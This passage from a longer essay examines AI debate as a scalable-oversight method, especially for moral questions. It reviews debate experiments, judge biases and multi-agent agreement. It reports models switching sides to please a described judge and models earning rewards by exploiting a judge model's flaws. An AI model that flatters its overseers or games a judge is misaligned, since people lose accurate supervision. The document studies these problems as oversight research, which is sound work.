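Experiments with prompts suggest that making a model more consistent in one way doesn't readily make it more consistent in others. As a simple substitute for training, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. The share of large discrepancies between its answers to a question and its opposite fell from 10.9 to 2.9 percent, but the share between its answers to paraphrases rose from 12.5 to 17.3 percent. Lee and colleagues found that asking models to consider moral principles before answering could reduce how often they said "no" to both questions in a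 pair, but in some cases the models began to say "yes" to both more often.

Giving a model a moral rule to follow makes its answers more consistent, at least by the measure Bonagiri and colleagues used. With a relevant rule of thumb in the prompt, GPT-3.5's consistency score on 500 questions rose from 0.438 to 0.548. But a bad rule would probably have made the answers more alike too, so the improvement gives us no reason to think the rule was correct.

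Developers could check whether training moves a model toward right or wrong answers by including pairs whose answer nobody seriously doubts, such as whether it is wrong to torture a cat for fun. If the model contradicts itself on some of these pairs before training, they can count how many it answers correctly in both cases afterwards. They should also keep some kinds of matched case out of the training, because a model may become consistent on the kinds it was trained on without becoming more consistent elsewhere. A good result on the easy pairs would show that training can correct errors, but the model might still become consistently wrong on the contested pairs.

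## Debate between models over contested claims

When a model's answers to two matched cases contradict each other, we know that at least one is false, but not which. In a debate, a judge decides. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that someone who couldn't find the right answer alone would recognize it after watching a capable opponent attack the wrong one.

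### How a debate works

In a debate, two models each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which model gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, so during training both models learn to say whatever wins. They may give the same answer, so neither has to lie.

In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where a judge should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The possible arguments and replies form an enormous tree, but a debate follows only one branch, so this one never covers beaches or prices. If both debaters are skilled, they choose the arguments most likely to win, so when Alice relies on the passport and loses, that is some evidence that her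 other arguments would have failed too.

Debate assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a particular setting. Their main reason for hope is that a liar has to keep a false story coherent. An honest debater can pick any fact that bears on a false claim and ask how the two fit together. The liar then has to invent an explanation that fits all the earlier ones and whatever the judge can check.

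An informal test of debate used a picture that only the debaters could see. Suppose the picture shows a cat and the liar says it shows a dog. The honest debater marks a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that a blade of grass would also make the top or bottom of the rectangle green. The debaters continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest debater reveals to the judge.

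A more formal experiment used handwritten digits, with an image classifier as the judge. Given six random pixels of an image, the classifier chose the right digit 59.4 percent of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9 percent of games if the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance. If any wrong digit counted as a win for the liar, the honest program won only 74.4 percent. The liar therefore won more than twice as often when it didn't have to commit to one digit.

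### A dispute that ends in arithmetic

Suppose a dishonest debater says there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add, and can check whether one small number is prime, but has no time to check a hundred. The honest debater asks the dishonest one how many primes are in each half of the range. The two counts have to add up to 26, so at least one must be too high. The honest debater says which one, and they keep dividing that half the same way until they reach a single number the judge can check.

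| Numbers in dispute | Primes according to the liar | Actual primes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51 to 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76 to 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89 to 100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89 to 94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89 to 91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 91 is prime | 91 = 7 × 13 |

The judge divides 91 by 7 and knows that the liar's total was wrong. A debater who had said 25 could have answered any such questions without being refuted, because she could have given a true count each time.

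Irving and colleagues use the same procedure for ranges too large for anyone to check. They prove that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can make only quick checks could settle any question in the class PSPACE, which includes perfect play in many board games. With a single adviser, the same judge could settle only questions in the class NP, whose answers are quick to check once someone supplies the evidence. The proof assumes that the judge evaluates the last step correctly.

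### A dispute that ends with the judge

Now suppose the question is whether the law should let doctors help dying patients end their lives. Alice says it should, because patients are entitled to decide how much suffering to accept. Bob objects that relatives will pressure some patients into asking. Alice replies that two doctors would have to interview each patient alone. Bob says they would still miss some cases. After comparing evidence from countries with such laws, they estimate that 5 of every 1,000 patients who used the law would die because of pressure that nobody noticed (a figure invented for this example). So far the debate resembles the one about primes, because each objection has narrowed the dispute and the judge could check the estimate.

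Alice then argues that the law is justified because it would spare 995 people suffering they did not want. Bob argues that the state may not accept five wrongful deaths to spare other people a few weeks of pain. Alice looks for an inconsistency in the judge's beliefs. She says the judge already thinks patients may refuse life support, even though relatives could pressure them into that too. Bob answers that letting a patient die is different from helping to kill her.

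The judge now has to decide whether that difference matters and how much. Alice and Bob may have no smaller question left that would settle it, so two judges who agree on all the facts may pick different winners because they give different weight to a patient's choice and to protection from pressure.

Some moral debates can be settled more securely. If Bob's case had depended on doctors missing half of the pressured patients, evidence could have refuted it. Other debates come down to a premise that hardly anyone doubts, such as that it is wrong to hurt an animal for fun. But policy questions often combine a factual dispute with a judgment about how much different things matter. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions which of two immigration policies is more socially beneficial as a question models could debate, but does not include it among the debates whose winner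 is easy to identify.

A debate also follows one line of argument, while many decisions require weighing several considerations. Irving and colleagues suggest that one debater could summarize all the considerations and let the other attack any part of the summary. They say this works perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but may not work otherwise. Pluralists deny that values can be added up in this way. Several weak reasons can also make a strong case together, so Alice shouldn't win by showing that one of Bob's reasons is weak. Irving and colleagues would have debaters state how strong each point is, so that an opponent could attack a point only if it was overstated. But in a moral debate, the judge would need a view about how strong the point really was.

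### What the proposers said about values

Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that people might expect debate to work for questions about cats and dogs but not for complex moral questions. They wondered whether debaters could argue people out of "initially wrong moral sentiments".

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) aim to train models on the answers people would give if they had overcome their biases, knew everything relevant and could think for as long as they liked, rather than on what is objectively good, which they say is "not yet available as a target for AI training". They call this reflective equilibrium and hope that debate can approximate it. A successful debate would then show what the judge would believe after reflection. That belief could still be false, as it could be for the person whose considered judgments include a duty to kill at random.

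Irving and Askell expect some moral disagreements to remain even then. In those cases they want an AI system to choose an action that is reasonable on every view, or to leave the matter to people. They think doing nothing is usually a safe fallback, although a driver whose brakes have failed has to swerve one way or the other. Doing nothing is a good fallback when the alternative is a drastic step that can wait, but it helps less with assisted dying, because keeping the present law favours one side.

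Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. It may help a judge who is willing to give up a prejudice once somebody points it out, but it may make a judge who likes hearing the prejudice confirmed do worse, because debaters will learn to confirm it. Irving and Askell suspect that debate works only for judges above some threshold of ability, but they call this only an intuition.

Testing judges on moral questions is hard because researchers need to know the right answer. Irving and Askell therefore recommend starting with questions that the experimenters can answer, and they suggest one moral test that needs only a partial answer. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés and found that employers responded at different rates to otherwise identical applicants depending on whether their names sounded white or African American. We may not know whether a particular applicant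 deserves an interview, but most people agree that the name shouldn't decide it. Researchers could therefore apply the matched-case test to the judge instead of the model, by checking whether names affect judges less after a debate.

### Experiments on factual questions

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and replies to the judge's questions. Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time.

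The early successes depended on giving the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters had read a story that the judges had not, and the judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also hid the text from the judges but used language models as debaters. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

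Later results were less favourable. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that debate beat consultancy, but they call consultancy a weak standard because the consultant is often wrong. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Elasky and colleagues (2026) reported that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

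That condition matters for ethics. A model may well know more than the judge about medicine, law and the effects of past policies, but it is much less clear that the model knows better how to weigh a patient's choice against the risk of pressure. We should therefore expect debate to help more with the factual parts of a moral question than with weighing the considerations at the end.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on claims that were factual, although people disagreed about them politically. The main experiment used 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. Experts had checked the claims against scientific articles. The judges were 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, and OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters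 and the consultants. The table gives the judges' accuracy in percent before and after each procedure.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Mainstream views | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 55.9 |
| Sceptical views | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |

Debate helped both groups, although its advantage over consultancy among the sceptics could be due to chance. The main danger of consultancy was that judges would abandon correct answers. When a consultant argued for a falsehood to a judge who had started out right, the judge gave in about half the time. These results are good evidence that prior views don't always prevent people from learning from a debate, at least when both sides can cite published measurements. In a debate about assisted dying, judges would see measurements of how often relatives apply pressure, but none of how much that pressure matters.

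*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on unfamiliar claims about science and technology, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as both debaters. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. Each debater had to defend its claim as part of a consistent general position, so judges who accepted the true position should also have done better on related claims. In a separate test, human judges' accuracy on related claims rose from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, but the increase could be due to chance. Among model judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, which may also be due to chance.

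### Persuading the judge

When researchers know the right answer, they can test whether judges chose a side because it was right or because it argued well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read and judged debates about detective stories in which one model accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches using rhetorical devices such as needless jargon, which moved judges an average of 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. Ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect, since the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one model in a preliminary test. Speaking order mattered more, with judges right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second.

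People can learn to discount a bad adviser if they find out when it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with single advisers on questions about science, logic and probability. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right adviser 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent of the time. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 and 48 percent, so people followed the wrong adviser at least as often as the right one. Being right helped an adviser only when the person was already very confident. The study did not test debates, where an opponent might have exposed the bad advice. But people who judge moral debates also lack feedback, because nobody can show them the correct answer afterwards.

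*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* comes closest to testing debate itself on moral questions. It used 145 scenarios, most of them moral dilemmas and the rest contested matters of opinion, and had four models debate them with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. All these models are now old. Before some of the debates, the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with a model's own and let the model choose a side. The models often switched to the side the judge would favor, but they rarely abandoned their own view when no judge was described.

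The real judge, instructed to be objective, chose the same answer about 85 percent of the time across repeated debates on the same scenario, whichever model defended it. The researchers suspect that the judge's prior views strongly influenced its choices. Some answers may also have been easier to defend, since the set included clear cases.

Models won more often when they argued for what they believed, which the study treats as support for the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the debaters and the judge may have learned similar moral views from similar training, so a debater defending its own belief would usually be defending something the judge already accepted. When GPT-5 compared individual arguments in the same study, it generally rated those against a model's own beliefs as clearer and more relevant. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that insincere arguments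 are worse.

A better test would give the same moral debate to human judges with different values, much as Rahman and colleagues used judges with different views about COVID-19. If judges who started on opposite sides moved towards the same answer, that would be some evidence that the debate had given them a reason independent of their starting values. If they came to agree about the facts but still divided according to their values, the verdict would mostly reflect which judges had been chosen.

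Legal questions avoid part of this problem. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model how a US, English or Irish court should decide a case, which specifies whose standards to apply. A moral debate has no comparable authority unless somebody chooses one, and that choice can determine the result.

Training makes persuasion a larger concern, because debaters learn whatever persuades the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that training by debate made a model less likely to earn rewards by exploiting flaws in a model judge. But the task was mathematics, where an opponent can point to the faulty line. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained a model, without an opponent, to write better moral arguments, and it became more willing to accept the way a question was framed.

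### Agreement among the debaters

In some systems, models discuss a question until they agree, without a judge. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested this on 1,000 everyday quarrels from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, selected because they had divided readers most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now well behind the best models, had up to four rounds to agree on who was at fault. The researchers told them to find the correct verdict and not to change their minds merely to reach agreement.

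When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered at the same time, they agreed immediately on 66 percent of the quarrels. In these debates GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on only 3 percent of all the quarrels, compared with 28 percent for Claude. But when the models answered in turn and Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it in the first round almost 90 percent of the time. When GPT-4.1 went first, they agreed in the first round only 40 percent of the time.

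The speaking order also affected the verdicts. When all three models took part, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, they cleared the person telling the story in over 70 percent of the quarrels. This tendency disappeared when Claude spoke second. If a quarrel has one correct verdict, and the same models agree on different verdicts in different orders, at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

Models that reached agreement also came to cite more of the same values. The overlap rose by 30 to 60 percent, compared with 6 to 17 percent in discussions that ended in disagreement. One model may have convinced another, or a model that adopted a verdict may simply have copied the reasons for it. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) mentions earlier research on "silent agreement", in which models give in to the majority. Either way, the final answers would fit together well, and a reader who saw only those answers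 couldn't tell how the models came to agree.

### What an opponent can expose

Debate has a clear advantage over methods that search for coherent labels, because it can expose contradictions they may miss. Internal coherence maximization (ICM), for example, checks only two claims at a time, so it would miss the contradiction among the slaveholding society's three claims about liberty. A debater arguing against slavery has a reason to look for this kind of conflict and can present all three claims to the judge together. The opponent must then say which claim to give up, and the debater can show what else the judge would then have to reject.

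An opponent can also point out problems that the judge can recognize, by raising cases the judge had not thought about, as Alice did with life support, and by attacking false factual premises. If a defender of slavery says that enslaved people cannot learn to read, the opponent can produce a letter that one of them wrote.

Debate is less likely to expose a false premise when the judge and both debaters share it. Suppose two models debate whether a country should farm chickens in cages or in crowded barns, and everyone involved assumes that the suffering of chickens doesn't matter. The debate would be about prices and disease, and it could correct many factual errors and still end in a serious moral mistake. Even a debater that noticed the assumption might do better to ignore it, since a judge that thinks suffering is irrelevant would give no credit for raising it. Training would then teach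 models not to mention suffering.

Defenders of debate can reply that only one debater needs to find the missing argument, and that both have a reason to look for it because they are rewarded for winning. A model trained on a lot of moral philosophy will be able to make the case for counting animal suffering. This is a strong reply if hearing that case would change the judge's mind. But the debater who makes the case will lose if the judge would reject it, as many judges in a slaveholding society would have rejected the case for abolition.

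Michael and colleagues defend debate more cautiously. They ask judges for probabilities, so a judge who learns nothing from a confusing debate can say so. Debate could then be useful without settling every question, provided judges are not confidently wrong. Rahman and colleagues found that debate made judges' confidence more accurate than consultancy did, but the judges were still overconfident, especially when more than 80 percent sure. If everyone shared a moral premise, a judge would have no reason to feel unsure about it.

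Debaters can also argue that a question has no clear answer, and Irving and colleagues want judges to reward this when a debater can justify it. In the holiday example, Alice could say that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To rebut her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no incomparable advantage of Alaska offsets. In the assisted-dying debate, a model could win by showing that the answer depends on how one weighs choice against protection. But Irving and colleagues warn that debate becomes useless if the best strategy is always to say that nobody can know. Debaters could often use that strategy on moral questions, even to avoid condemning slavery.

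More varied judges could help expose a shared premise. Carro and colleagues had panels of model judges discuss factual claims. When the judges were all alike, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to change its answer than a lone judge with the wrong one. On diverse panels, this pattern reversed. In a slaveholding society, a panel that included enslaved people would have heard objections that a panel of slaveholders did not think of. Irving and Askell point out that a majority vote can still make a bad judgment more certain. Someone also has to decide who sits on the panel.

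*KITA AI* (2026) describes a system for debating public policy that doesn't have to produce a single winner. Its models represent different groups of people and ethical outlooks, and the system reports the likely results of each position according to several sets of values. If the models fail to agree, it reports that as a finding. For assisted dying, a legislator could learn from such a report how many patients each policy would probably affect, and which policy looks better when choice or protection is given the most weight. The legislator would still have to decide which weights were right.
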